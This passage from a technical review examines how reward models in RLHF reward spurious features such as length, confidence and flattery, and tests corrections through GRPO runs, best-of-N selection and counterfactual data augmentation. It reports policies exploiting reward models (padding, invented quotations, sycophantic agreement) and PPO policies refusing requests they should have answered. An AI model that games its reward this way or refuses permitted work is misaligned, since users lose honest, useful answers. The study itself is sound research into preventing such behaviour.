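With real data, no average is exactly unchanged, so the classes need tolerances. Lamparth and colleagues set them by the statistical error of each measurement and count drift if any feature exceeds its tolerance. With ten independent features and 95% intervals, this rule would find drift about 40% of the time when there was none. Small samples cause the opposite error because their wide intervals can hide real drift. A developer who measures flattery on only a few responses is more likely to conclude that it did not change. Readers therefore need the width of the interval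 to judge a report of no drift.

Finally, the classes compare only averages. If a correction made half the answers more flattering and the other half less flattering by the same amount, the average would not change.

A full pair of training runs takes a lot of compute, so Lamparth and colleagues suggest testing a corrected reward with best-of-N or a short run of PPO or GRPO. They also recommend using at least two base policies of different origins, because in the theorem, changing the base policy alone produces four different outcomes. Best-of-N takes less compute than a short training run, but it can't reveal padding or other behaviors that a policy would acquire only during training.

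### A length penalty during GRPO

Lamparth and colleagues tested the idea in training with a fixed length penalty. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, with GRPO on prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of varied instructions. The proxy reward was the score from the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model built on Llama, minus 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They did four runs of 600 steps for each penalty, each with a different random seed.

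They then tested the policies on other tasks. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. TriviaQA consists of open factual questions, and the model gave its best answer to each with a probability that it was right. In the sycophancy test, they questioned the model's answers and counted how often it changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| Measurement | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
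|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| Correct answers abandoned when questioned | 0.65 | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) | 0.65 (0.59–0.70) | 0.60 (0.54–0.66) |

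At the higher penalty, answers became shorter and stated confidence rose, while accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 15 percentage points. MMLU accuracy and sycophancy did not change significantly. Confidence also became less informative, as the chance that a correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.72 to 0.65. No consistent rescaling of the stated probabilities could repair that. Training without a penalty did not change accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused the damage.

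Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful substitution, with TriviaQA accuracy as the true reward and stated confidence as the spurious feature. They attribute it to a length penalty, which discourages hedges because they add words, and to reward models' existing tendency to prefer confident answers. The same Skywork model scored direct answers above hedged ones in the earlier tests on grade-school maths, but the researchers did not check whether it gave higher scores for confidence in the trained policies' responses.

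The result meets their definition, but the explanation accounts for only part of it. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, with 0.04 of the increase coming from higher confidence and 0.15 from lower accuracy. Something else must explain the policy's lower accuracy, because stating a higher probability does not make an answer wrong.

The policy may have refused more questions or given answers too terse for the grader to accept. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure refusals but consider them an unlikely cause, partly because the grader compared answers with the known correct ones. That comparison does not rule out refusals, because such a grader would mark them as wrong. The unchanged MMLU score suggests that the policy kept most of its knowledge, since those questions required only a single letter.

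Accuracy must also have varied a good deal between runs. The interval for the higher penalty is 0.29 to 0.52, whereas sampling error alone on 1,000 questions would give each run an interval of about ±0.03. Some seeds probably lost much more accuracy than others. Four seeds are enough to show that accuracy fell, but too few to estimate the typical loss.

The penalty was large relative to the length bias it had to correct. Without it, training raised the average length by only 12 tokens. A penalty of 4 was enough to bring answers slightly below their original length, with a small and uncertain fall in accuracy. A penalty of 8 left them 22 tokens shorter than before training. This penalty gives an answer 4 more points for being 50 tokens shorter, and under the Bradley-Terry formula a 4-point lead means winning 98% of comparisons.

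The training runs also limited answers to 256 tokens, which left little room for the growth in length that a correction is supposed to prevent. They used one small policy, one reward model and one set of prompts. The researchers chose the penalty by hand, so the runs could not test whether an estimated penalty would become inaccurate during training. The experiment is evidence that pressure against one feature can damage others, but it does not show what would happen with a correction estimated on the base policy's responses.

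### Refusals and other side effects

In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had seen a different side effect of a length penalty. They trained Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B with PPO and the kind of fixed penalty that Singhal and colleagues had tested. As Lamparth and colleagues describe the results, the penalized policies' win rate, with GPT-4 as judge, still fell late in training. The remaining problem was that the policies were too cautious and refused requests they should have answered.

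This shows that controlling length does not by itself prevent over-optimization. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the refusals, because Miao and colleagues gave examples of them but did not measure whether an unpenalized policy refused as often. PPO might have produced the same refusals without a penalty. But a refusal is short, so a length penalty would favour it over a full answer that the reward model scored equally well.

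The reward model in the GRPO experiment had many other weaknesses that a policy could exploit. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026), Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy rewrote responses without changing their length and compared that model's scores with the judgements of a strong language model. Lamparth and colleagues report that 10 of 17 candidate features raised a response's reward score but lowered the language model's assessment of it. These features included triple spaces between words, invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official. Wang and colleagues caution that these results do not show whether a policy would learn any of these habits during training.

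### Two published corrections under best-of-N

A second experiment by Lamparth and colleagues is closer to how developers would use an estimated correction. They took the LOESS and probe corrections already fitted to the five public reward models and used the corrected scores to select the highest-scoring of 64 responses to each held-out prompt. The prompts were 512 AlpacaEval instructions and 807 grade-school maths problems.

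LOESS nearly removed the pooled correlation between length and score on AlpacaEval, so it passed the test it was designed for. But best-of-N chooses among responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the average size of the correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116 on AlpacaEval and from 0.076 to 0.096 on the maths problems.

The next table compares the selected answers. The win rates are against the answers the uncorrected reward model chose, as scored by AlpacaEval's automatic judge with an adjustment for length.

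| Reward model | AlpacaEval win rate: LOESS | Probe | Maths accuracy: uncorrected | LOESS | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 50.4% | 54.4% | 32.8% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 48.7% | 46.2% | 71.5% | 67.9% | 71.3% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 50.1% | 51.5% | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 48.2% | 51.7% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 51.2% | 51.8% | 65.8% | 66.2% | 65.7% |

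On AlpacaEval, LOESS significantly improved the choices of two reward models, worsened those of two others and made no clear difference to the fifth. The probe improved the choices of every model except AllenAI's, where its 46.2% win rate was the largest loss in the experiment. On the maths problems, only two changes exceeded a percentage point. The probe raised DeBERTa's accuracy by 3.6 points, and LOESS lowered AllenAI's by the same amount.

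The responses used to fit and test the corrections came from the same policy, so these results do not illustrate the impossibility theorem. LOESS looked successful only because the pooled correlation was the wrong measurement. The within-prompt correlations on the same responses already showed the remaining bias.

The within-prompt correlation, though a better measure, did not predict the quality of the chosen answers either, so the answers themselves had to be tested. With LOESS, the smallest Skywork model ended with the strongest within-prompt correlation of any model on AlpacaEval, yet its choices improved. The probe brought the AllenAI model's correlation almost to zero, but its choices became much worse. That model had little length bias to remove, so the probe may mainly have removed information about quality.

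Except for the probe's results with DeBERTa and AllenAI, the AlpacaEval win rates stayed within two points of 50%, a small effect in either direction. Lamparth and colleagues used LOESS at full strength without tuning it for each reward model, so a weaker correction might have avoided some of the losses. They treat their two negative LOESS results with some caution because the length-adjusted win rate can itself change with length. Their team includes developers of the probe, so an independent replication would help.

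The experiments did not measure flattery, confidence or other untargeted features in the selected answers, so the AllenAI losses could come from overcorrection or harmful substitution. Likewise, the probe's four gains on AlpacaEval could be clean successes or successes with drift.

### What thirty papers left unmeasured

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning and concluded that none reports enough evidence to establish a clean success. Five show true reward falling in at least one setting. For two of those five, the LOESS and probe corrections, the evidence is the best-of-N experiment above, in which the probe helped more often than it hurt. Another 12 report that the trained or selected responses improved, but do not report what happened to a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining 13 do not measure the true reward of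 the resulting policy.

The 12 works with reported improvements may well have produced better policies, and a developer who cares mainly about overall quality could reasonably use their methods. But their evidence can't support the stronger claim that a method removed one bias without affecting others. Many developers would accept a small rise in confidence in exchange for much better answers, although they would probably want to know about it.

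The standard is also new and demanding. It requires researchers to list the relevant spurious features in advance and measure each one after optimization, which few had reason to do before anyone had proposed these outcome classes. Still, some omissions are hard to defend. For example, none of the surveyed works measured how confident the policy's responses were, even though a length penalty discourages hedging and several studies had already found that reward models favour confident answers.

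Some of the reviewed papers contain direct evidence of a gap between the audit set and the trained policy. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, studied a method that trains the policy directly on preference pairs. Such a policy has an implicit reward, calculated from how much more probable each response has become than it was under the base policy. According to Lamparth and colleagues, this reward correlated only weakly with length on data like the training pairs, but substantially on the trained policy's own responses. A length penalty shortened the answers, but length still explained 19% to 37% of the variation in the implicit reward on the policy's responses in 11 of 12 penalized settings.

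A fixed test can also catch a bad correction if it includes the right prompts. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (2025), Bu, Huo and colleagues examined two ways of reducing a reward model's reliance on length: balancing the lengths in its training data, and giving it separate outputs for length and quality. According to Lamparth and colleagues' summary, both methods weakened the correlation with length but also made the model less accurate at predicting preferences. On prompts where people preferred the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled.

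## Training the reward model on controlled changes to a feature

A correction for length becomes outdated because the reward model rewards length, and training the policy then changes how length relates to quality. If lengthening an answer did not raise its score, a policy would gain nothing from padding and developers would have less to correct. Ordinary preference data can't teach a reward model not to reward added length, because several causal explanations fit the data equally well. Researchers have therefore added comparisons in which they control what differs between two answers, or restricted what the reward model can learn from existing comparisons.

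### One edited pair in the loss

The earlier linear reward model has a weight $w_c$ on care and a weight $w_\ell$ on length. In every original pair, one answer is one unit more careful and one unit longer than the other, and it wins 73% of the time. Any two weights that sum to 1 fit these labels equally well. Suppose training has settled on $w_c=0$ and $w_\ell=1$.

A researcher now pads a hasty answer until it is one unit longer, without improving it, and labels the two versions a tie. The Bradley-Terry loss treats a tie as half a win for each version:

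$$L=-\tfrac12\log\sigma(w_\ell)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-w_\ell),\qquad \frac{dL}{dw_\ell}=\sigma(w_\ell)-\tfrac12$$

At $w_\ell=1$, the reward model gives the padded version a 73% chance of winning, so the derivative is 0.23 and a gradient step of size 1 lowers the weight to 0.77. The model now gives the careful answers in the original pairs only a 68% chance of winning, and a step on those pairs raises both weights by 0.05. Repeating these steps shifts weight from length to care until $w_c=1$ and $w_\ell=0$, the only weights that fit both kinds of pair.

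The causal knowledge comes from the researcher, who labels the pair a tie after deciding that padding adds nothing. Raters biased toward length would have preferred the padded version, and their label would have kept the weight on length positive.

A policy trained on the new score may still write longer answers, because careful answers tend to be longer. This would be harmless, since the answers would also be more careful.

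### Same content, different length

*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2025) started from 50,000 comparisons in which the preferred answer was clearly longer. GPT-4o-mini then edited the answers. Some edits changed the length but kept the meaning, for example by adding filler or deleting repeated sentences. Others changed the content but kept the length, for example by removing a necessary detail or substituting a different fact. Answers were sorted into five length bins, and two answers in the same bin counted as equally long. A classifier checked whether each edit had kept or changed the meaning as intended.

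Kim and colleagues then looked for comparisons that a reference reward model had decided by length. Suppose the model scores a long answer A above a short answer B, but usually scores B above versions of A that are as short as B. They counted such a comparison as length-biased, which happened in 47% of cases. They then added two training pairs, one that ranks B above the shortened A and one that ranks A above an equally long version of A with worse content. This produced about 412,000 pairs.

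The label in favour of B is questionable because the original label favoured A and nobody judged the shortened version. If the editing model dropped a useful step when it shortened A, B may be better than the shortened version even though the original A was better than B. The classifier should detect large losses of meaning, but the reversal alone doesn't prove that the original preference was a mistake.

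Pairs of equal length also have a limited effect on an existing length bias. In the linear model, $\Delta\ell$ is zero for such a pair, so the pair can't change $w_\ell$ directly. It can raise $w_c$, and pairs of unequal length would then push $w_\ell$ down, but Kim and colleagues fine-tuned on the length-matched pairs. Their loss requires the winner's score to exceed the loser's by a margin instead of using the Bradley-Terry formula, but the same argument applies.

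The results partly fit that prediction. On comparisons where people had preferred a much shorter answer, an existing 3-billion-parameter reward model chose correctly 24.9% of the time. Fine-tuning only a small set of added weights left its accuracy at 24.8%. Fine-tuning the whole model, which can overwrite what it learned before, raised it to 49.3%. Guessing would score 50%, and the fully fine-tuned model's accuracy on RewardBench was also close to chance, at 50.6% compared with 48.6% before. The bias toward longer answers largely disappeared, but the model showed little ability in these tests to recognize the better answer.

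### Answers to other questions

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) creates new comparisons from existing answers without editing them. For each prompt, it combines the original pair of answers with four answers to two other prompts. An answer written for the prompt is labelled better than one written for another prompt, and two answers written for other prompts are labelled a tie. The six answers form 15 possible pairs, so each original comparison can supply 14 more.

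In these added pairs, when the question is about apples, a short answer about apples beats a long answer about taxes, and two answers about taxes tie whatever their lengths. The method therefore needs no list of spurious features, and it can reduce reliance on bold type, emojis or stock openings as well as on length. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, it raised RewardBench accuracy from 80.6% to 84.2%. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), which trains on responses designed to fool the reward model, also reports that the augmentation is effective.

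Liu and colleagues treat a feature as an artifact if it depends only on the responses, not the prompt. This definition excludes agreement with a user's mistaken guess, because whether an answer agrees depends on what the user said. It also includes some desirable features, such as truth. A true statement about history and a false one count as a tie when the question is about cooking, although truth is worth rewarding whether or not the statement is on topic.

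The method also assumes that what the reward model learns from off-topic answers carries over to relevant ones. The model could instead learn to check relevance first, treat the answers as tied if both are off-topic, and prefer the longer one if both are relevant. That rule would fit all the added pairs, and it would fit the original pairs as well as a length preference does. Liu and colleagues offer a proof that their training removes the causal path from artifacts to the preference label, but the proof relies on the added pairs and doesn't exclude this rule.

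Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, combine borrowed questions with edits to quality. Their method, CROME, first has a language model list the attributes that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy and relevance. The language model then rewrites a weak answer to improve one attribute, or a strong answer to damage one. The better version wins the resulting comparison. Both the original and edited pairs also appear under an unrelated question with a tie label, and the two kinds of added pair enter the loss as

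$$-\sum_{\text{quality pairs}}\log\sigma(\Delta)\;-\;\lambda\sum_{\text{ties}}\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

where $\Delta$ is the score difference, taken as winner minus loser in the quality pairs, and $\lambda$ is 1 in their experiments. The original comparisons enter the first sum too. From the added pairs, the researchers keep only those on which an ordinary reward model was wrong or unsure.

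The ties address a side effect of the quality edits. Making an explanation clearer may also make it longer, and the reward model would then again attribute the preference partly to length. When both versions are paired with an unrelated question, the clarity no longer helps, so labeling them a tie trains the model not to reward the extra length by itself. Like RRM, this assumes that what the model learns from off-topic answers carries over to relevant ones.

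CROME scored higher than RRM on RewardBench with all three base models tested. With Gemma-2-9B, when the model compared two answers at once, accuracy was 81.2% for the ordinary reward model, 82.5% for RRM and 87.8% for CROME. When it scored each answer separately using the Bradley-Terry formula, accuracy was 79.1%, 83.5% and 85.5%, respectively. The largest gain over RRM was on safety prompts, but accuracy on the hardest chat comparisons fell from 69.2% to 65.8% in the Bradley-Terry version. On a benchmark that paraphrases prompts or inserts irrelevant text and code, CROME beat the alternatives on 21 of 23 transformations, none of which its training had targeted.

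Srivastava and colleagues also prove that, under idealized conditions, the error in the learned reward grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious features. One condition is that no quality attribute causes a spurious feature. Length violates this condition whenever making an answer more thorough also makes it longer, and the researchers acknowledge in discussing the ties that changes to quality can change surface features.

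### Penalizing dependence instead of editing

Editing needs a model that can change one feature at a time. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2025) avoids the need for such a model by adding a penalty to the ordinary loss. It sorts responses into bins by length and penalizes differences between the bins' score distributions, measured by maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions are identical. A strong enough penalty makes the score statistically independent of length.

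They call independence from length "merely a necessary condition" for a score that stays the same when only length changes. It is necessary in their causal graph, where the part of a response that length does not affect is independent of length. It is not necessary when thoroughness makes answers longer, as in the earlier example where length is thoroughness plus padding.

| Score | Correlation with length | Change when a policy adds one unit of padding |
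|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | 0.89 | 0 |
| Thoroughness − 4 × padding | 0 | −4 |

The first score equals the true reward, but the penalty would rule it out. The second passes, although it lowers the score for padding, which is harmless in this example. It is a scaled-up version of the earlier probe-corrected score, and a policy that exactly optimized it would gain only 45% as much thoroughness for the same KL divergence.

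Wang and colleagues found that stronger penalties moved shorter answers up the reward model's ranking, which they interpret as a reduction in length bias, though overcorrection would produce the same shift. They also tried a conditional version that applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers. This lets longer answers score higher on average if raters prefer them more often, but it still removes real effects of length within each group.

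The conditional penalty can reduce accuracy as well as bias. In a test on film reviews, the researchers built training data in which mentions of music, acting or comedy were correlated with positive reviews, then used PPO to train policies to classify the reviews. Averaged over the three topics, the conditional penalty reduced the measured bias from 18 points to 6, but accuracy fell from about 74% to 59%. The unconditional penalty reduced the bias to 12 points and raised accuracy to 88%. On Yelp and Amazon reviews, however, the conditional penalty usually produced less bias and higher accuracy than the unconditional one, so neither is a safe default.

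Yang and colleagues train a reward model without naming the features to remove. The model splits its internal representation of a response into two parts and computes the score from only the part they call causal. Limiting how much information the causal part can carry discourages irrelevant detail. A separate predictor is trained to predict the preferred answer from the other part, and the representation is trained to make that predictor fail. A reconstruction term keeps the split from losing information.

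None of these terms measures what happens when someone changes a feature. If length predicts the labels, the objective favors putting length in the supposedly causal part, so "causal" here means what predicts preferences after compression.

The method nevertheless did well in a demanding test. Yang and colleagues added the opening "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data, but to 30% of each in the test data. An ordinary reward model's accuracy fell from 70.6% to 59.2%, roughly as expected if the opening decided every comparison in which only one answer had it. The split model's accuracy fell by only 1.7 points, to 70.6%. The opening predicted the training labels very well, so the objective alone would suggest a larger drop. The result may depend on how strongly the information limit discourages the use of such a cue.

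### Rewrites change more than their target

Editing a text to intervene on one feature rarely changes only that feature. Suppose the editing model adds a small clarification while padding the hasty answer, so that the longer version is 0.3 units more careful. The tie label then requires $0.3\,w_c+w_\ell=0$. Since the original pairs require the weights to sum to 1, the reward model ends up with weights of 1.43 on care and −0.43 on length. It fits every label but penalizes length. If the padding instead makes the answer 0.3 units less careful, the same calculation gives 0.77 on care and 0.23 on length, so some length bias remains.

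The editing model also has its own style, and a reward model could learn to penalize that style rather than the absence of details. This could happen with Kim and colleagues' method because half of its new pairs compare an original answer with a version that GPT-4o-mini has damaged, and the original is always preferred. The risk is lower with CROME because its edited answer is preferred when the edit improves the original and rejected when the edit damages it.

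Srivastava and colleagues made tied pairs by paraphrasing answers and by rewriting a weak answer to match the content of a strong one. They acknowledge that a paraphrase may accidentally change the substance and that a rewrite never matches the content perfectly. Tied pairs made by placing both answers under an unrelated question gave the best RewardBench results, but the matched-content rewrites did best on the benchmark of transformed prompts, so imperfect rewrites can still help the reward model in ways that unrelated questions do not.

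*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a reward model responds to a feature such as positive tone, and deals with the editor's side effects by rewriting twice. Suppose the reward model gives 1 point for a positive tone and 0.5 for correct spelling, and the editor always fixes spelling mistakes. A positive review with typos scores 1 and its negative rewrite scores 0.5, so comparing them suggests that tone is worth only 0.5. Starting from a negative review with typos gives the opposite error, an estimate of 1.5.

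If the editor now makes the rewritten review positive again, it scores 1.5. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer of 1, because both have corrected spelling. For a response $y$ that begins with the feature, the estimate is

$$r\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big)-r\big(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

where $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ removes the feature and $\mathrm{Re}(y,1)$ adds it. Reber and colleagues prove that the average is unbiased if the editor's side effects don't depend on the direction of the edit, and if their effect on the score adds to that of the feature without interacting with it.

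The direction assumption is hard to satisfy for length. An editor may add examples when lengthening an answer and drop qualifications when shortening one. Rewriting twice would then measure the effect of length together with the effect of the added examples. The result can also depend on the starting point, because lengthening short answers may change the score by a different amount than shortening long ones. Lengthening is more relevant when a developer worries that training will pad the answers.

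Reber and colleagues used RATE to measure reward models, not to train them. But the same idea suggests that a better tied pair for training would be a lengthened answer and the version the editor makes by shortening it again. Both would have the editor's style, so the reward model couldn't use that style to tell them apart.

Fokoué suggests assigning response templates at random instead of editing finished answers. He proposes using them as an instrument, a source of random variation, to estimate how response quality affects preference, but he reports no experiment. A template that changes only the format seems better suited to measuring the effect of format than the effect of quality. Random length limits could similarly be used to measure the effect of length, though a strict limit would also force writers to omit content.

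### Features missing from the list

Kim and colleagues' edits address length, and Wang and colleagues' penalty addresses whichever feature the developer names. Neither gives a reason to expect the reward model to rely less on an unrelated feature, such as invented quotations. CROME uses a list of good attributes instead of bad ones. That list is probably shorter, but if the language model doesn't include honest uncertainty in it, no edited pair trains the reward model to score honest uncertainty higher.

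A reward model can have many weaknesses. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on 1,203 pairs covering 13 ways to make a bad response look good, and found severe failures on particular patterns. Its remedy removes directions associated with selected patterns from the reward model's final weights, much as the probe correction does. This requires examples of the patterns, which developers can't supply for weaknesses they don't know about.

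### Results with trained and selected policies

The evaluations of all five training methods went beyond fixed pairs of responses, which can't show what a policy will do. The table compares the reward model trained with each method to an ordinary one. The measures differ too much to rank the methods.

| Method | How the policy used the reward model | Outcome | Ordinary | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
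| Kim and colleagues | PPO | Length-adjusted win rate against Llama-2-7B-chat | 19.0% | 37.2% |
| Liu and colleagues | Training on preference pairs | Length-adjusted win rate, AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5% | 52.5% |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Best of 32 | Wins in direct comparison, one third tied | 21.9% | 44.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | PPO | Prompts where all 50 answers say "Yes, you are right" | 92.7% | 62.6%; conditional 19.8% |
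| Yang and colleagues | PPO | Correct final answers, maths | 67.8% | 74.0% |

Liu and colleagues trained their policies with direct preference optimization, which learns from a set of pairs without sending each new response back to the reward model. Neither that method nor the best-of-N test of CROME gives a policy much opportunity to find new ways of exploiting the reward model, so both provide weaker evidence than the PPO results about whether a policy would find them.

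Part of CROME's gain may come from the stronger model that writes the edits. When the open model Gemma-3-27B-IT replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash, CROME's lead over RRM on RewardBench fell from 5.3 points to 2.6. Srivastava and colleagues stress that CROME still led, which suggests that the method contributes something beyond the editing model's knowledge.

Wang and colleagues tested agreement using artificial data in which the phrase appeared in 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. The test shows that their penalty can weaken a strong, known cue during PPO, but real flattery takes many forms that counting a phrase would not catch. On ordinary instructions, they report a better trade-off between length and win rate than a length penalty achieved.

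Kim and colleagues' result is puzzling because the reward model that produced the better policy scored close to chance on RewardBench. The average answer fell from 2,048 characters to 1,118, and the win rate without length adjustment rose only from 28.5% to 32.6%. Shorter answers alone don't explain the improvement, since another method's policy averaged 1,026 characters and won much less often. The reward model may have learned something about content from the edited pairs that RewardBench doesn't measure. The main results cover win rate and length, not whether the shorter answers also became more confident or more flattering.

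Yang and colleagues' maths experiment has the clearest measure of true reward, because it checks final answers against known solutions. Three comparison reward models had similar accuracy on fixed pairs, between 66.1% and 68.3%. After PPO, the policies trained on them got between 48.0% and 72.5% of answers correct, compared with 66.9% for the starting policy. In the worst run, the predicted reward kept rising as the share of correct answers fell. With the split model, predicted reward and the policy's accuracy rose together.

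## Keeping the correction valid with few expert labels

A developer buys 1,000 expert labels on the base policy's responses, fits a correction and starts training. A few hundred steps later, the answers are longer and sound more confident, and the correction may no longer match the reward model's errors. Another 1,000 labels would show whether it does, but experts are expensive. The developer can try to reuse the old labels, or buy a few new ones and choose carefully when to collect them and which responses to label.

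### Reweighting the old labels

To reuse old labels, the developer can apply the standard remedy for covariate shift and weight each response by how much more probable it has become:

$$w(x,y)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

Statisticians call this importance weighting. In expectation, the weighted average of the old errors equals the average error under the current policy. Both probabilities come directly from the two language models.

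Unfortunately, a few responses soon carry nearly all the weight. The effective sample size is the number of fresh labels that would give about the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w^2]}$$

Suppose training changes only one normally distributed feature, raising its mean by $d$ standard deviations. A response $z$ standard deviations above the base mean then has weight $w = e^{dz-d^2/2}$. The average of $w^2$ over base responses is $e^{d^2}$, so the effective sample size is a fraction $e^{-d^2}$ of the number of labels. This fraction falls faster for comparisons, because both responses in a pair have to resemble the current policy's.

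| Shift in the mean ($d$) | Value of 1,000 labelled responses | Value of 1,000 labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 779 | 607 |
| 1 | 368 | 135 |
| 2 | 18 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | under 0.001 |

At $d=3$, only about one base-policy response in 740 reaches the current policy's average, so the estimate depends on the expert labels for one or two responses. This problem can be hard to detect from the weights, because an effective sample size calculated from the sample never falls below one and is highest when the responses that should carry most of the weight are missing.

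Shifts in several independent features add up. If four features each move by one standard deviation, 1,000 labels are reduced to an effective 18, the same as if one feature moves by two. For whole responses, the effective share of labels is at most $e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$, whatever the distributions. At a KL divergence of 10, which is modest for a PPO run, 1,000 labels are equivalent to less than a twentieth of one label.

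The correct weights are unusable, but a developer could compute weights from length alone, which would be much more even. This assumes that the reward model's average error at each length hasn't changed. Padding breaks that assumption. In the earlier example of a policy that pads every answer, length weights would give an estimated error of zero when the true error is 0.8.

### Retraining the reward model with weights

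Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply importance weights when training the reward model. A reward model can't match human preferences everywhere, so it fits best where it has data. They argue that once the policy changes, the best fit on base-policy responses is no longer the best fit on current ones, and more base-policy data won't fix this. They periodically retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, weighting each pair by the product of its two probability ratios.

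Their error bound is proportional to the largest weight, so doubling that weight means about four times as many comparisons are needed for the same guarantee. To limit the weights, they use a version of the ratio that cannot exceed 10 and raise it to the power 0.001, which makes the weights nearly equal. No pair can have a weight above about 1.002, and a pair that has become a million times less likely still has a weight of 0.986.

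The method still raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6%, averaged over three seeds, for a 1-billion-parameter model that summarizes Reddit posts. A larger reward model was used to label preferences and judge the results. When GPT-4.1 nano was used for both instead, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The whole procedure took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for ordinary PPO.

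It is much less clear that the weights cause the improvement. Each time Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model, they also start measuring the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the base policy. In a single-seed test, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two thirds of the gain therefore came without any reweighting. None of these tests retrained the reward model with equal weights, so the remaining four points could come from retraining itself.

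*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) analyses such weights theoretically in a simpler setting. A response is a list of independent normal variables, and the true reward depends on them through a single unknown direction (a single-index model). A two-layer network must first find this direction and then fit the curve that relates it to reward. Each labelled response has weight $e^{y/\beta}$, where $y$ is its noisy reward label. This is roughly the factor by which the exactly optimal policy at that $\beta$ would change the response's probability, so the reward model's training emphasizes responses that policy optimization would make more likely.

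If beta is too small before the network has found the direction, a few misleading high-reward examples dominate. Beta can be lowered afterwards, but this requires more labels. For a curve with an ordinary rounded peak, the bound on the error from limited data scales as $\beta^{-1.375}n^{-1/4}$. Halving beta therefore takes about 45 times as many labels to keep that expression constant.

The factor is larger if the weights come from an existing reward model's scores instead of the labels. In the worst case, with ten independent directions in the first layer, the same calculation puts it at about 16,000. These figures come from upper bounds and leave out a coverage term that also depends on beta, so they aren't forecasts. Higuchi and colleagues did not test language models, but their analysis gives a reason to choose beta based on the number of labels available. With few labels, a developer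 may have to use a larger beta than they would like.

### What 100 fresh labels can measure

Labels on the current policy's responses avoid the weights altogether. The developer draws $n$ responses at random, has experts label them, and averages the errors:

$$\hat b=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r(x_i,y_i)-Y_i\big)$$

Subtracting $\hat b$ from the proxy's average over $N$ current responses gives the prediction-powered estimate of quality. Its standard error is

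$$\sqrt{\frac{s_r^2}{N}+\frac{s_e^2}{n}}$$

where $s_r$ and $s_e$ are the standard deviations of the proxy score and of its error. In the earlier example with 100 labels, it is 0.10, half of what the expert labels alone would give. The estimate includes the error left by a changed relation, a poor fit, an omitted feature or a lack of overlap, though it can't tell these apart.

The method saves fewer expert labels when each label is just yes or no. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the exact variance for that case. Suppose 70% of answers are acceptable, and a model judge accepts 95% of those but also 40% of the bad ones. With 100 expert labels and 10,000 judged answers, the standard error is 3.9 percentage points, compared with 4.6 from the expert labels alone, an improvement that would otherwise take about 40 more expert labels. With very few expert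 labels, the method can do worse than ignoring the judge, which is one reason the software described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) requires at least 15.

The developer can use the average error to decide how far to discount the reported score, but subtracting a constant doesn't correct the ranking that training uses. Correcting the ranking requires knowing how the error varies with a feature such as length, which is harder to measure. If length has a standard deviation of 50 tokens and the errors scatter by 1 point, 100 labels give the slope to within ±0.39 points per 100 tokens. If the labels instead cover two responses to each of 50 prompts, to remove differences between prompts, the interval widens to ±0.55. With 100 ordinary labels, the developer might miss a slope of 0.5, which would distort training considerably.

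### When to buy them

Suppose the policy will drift by two standard deviations in four equal stages. If the developer buys all 1,000 labels at the start, they will be equivalent to 18 fresh ones by the end. If she instead buys 250 at the start of each stage and reweights the older ones, the 1,000 labels will be equivalent to about 318 fresh ones by the end. But the correction's interval will be twice as wide in the first stage, when she has only 250 labels.

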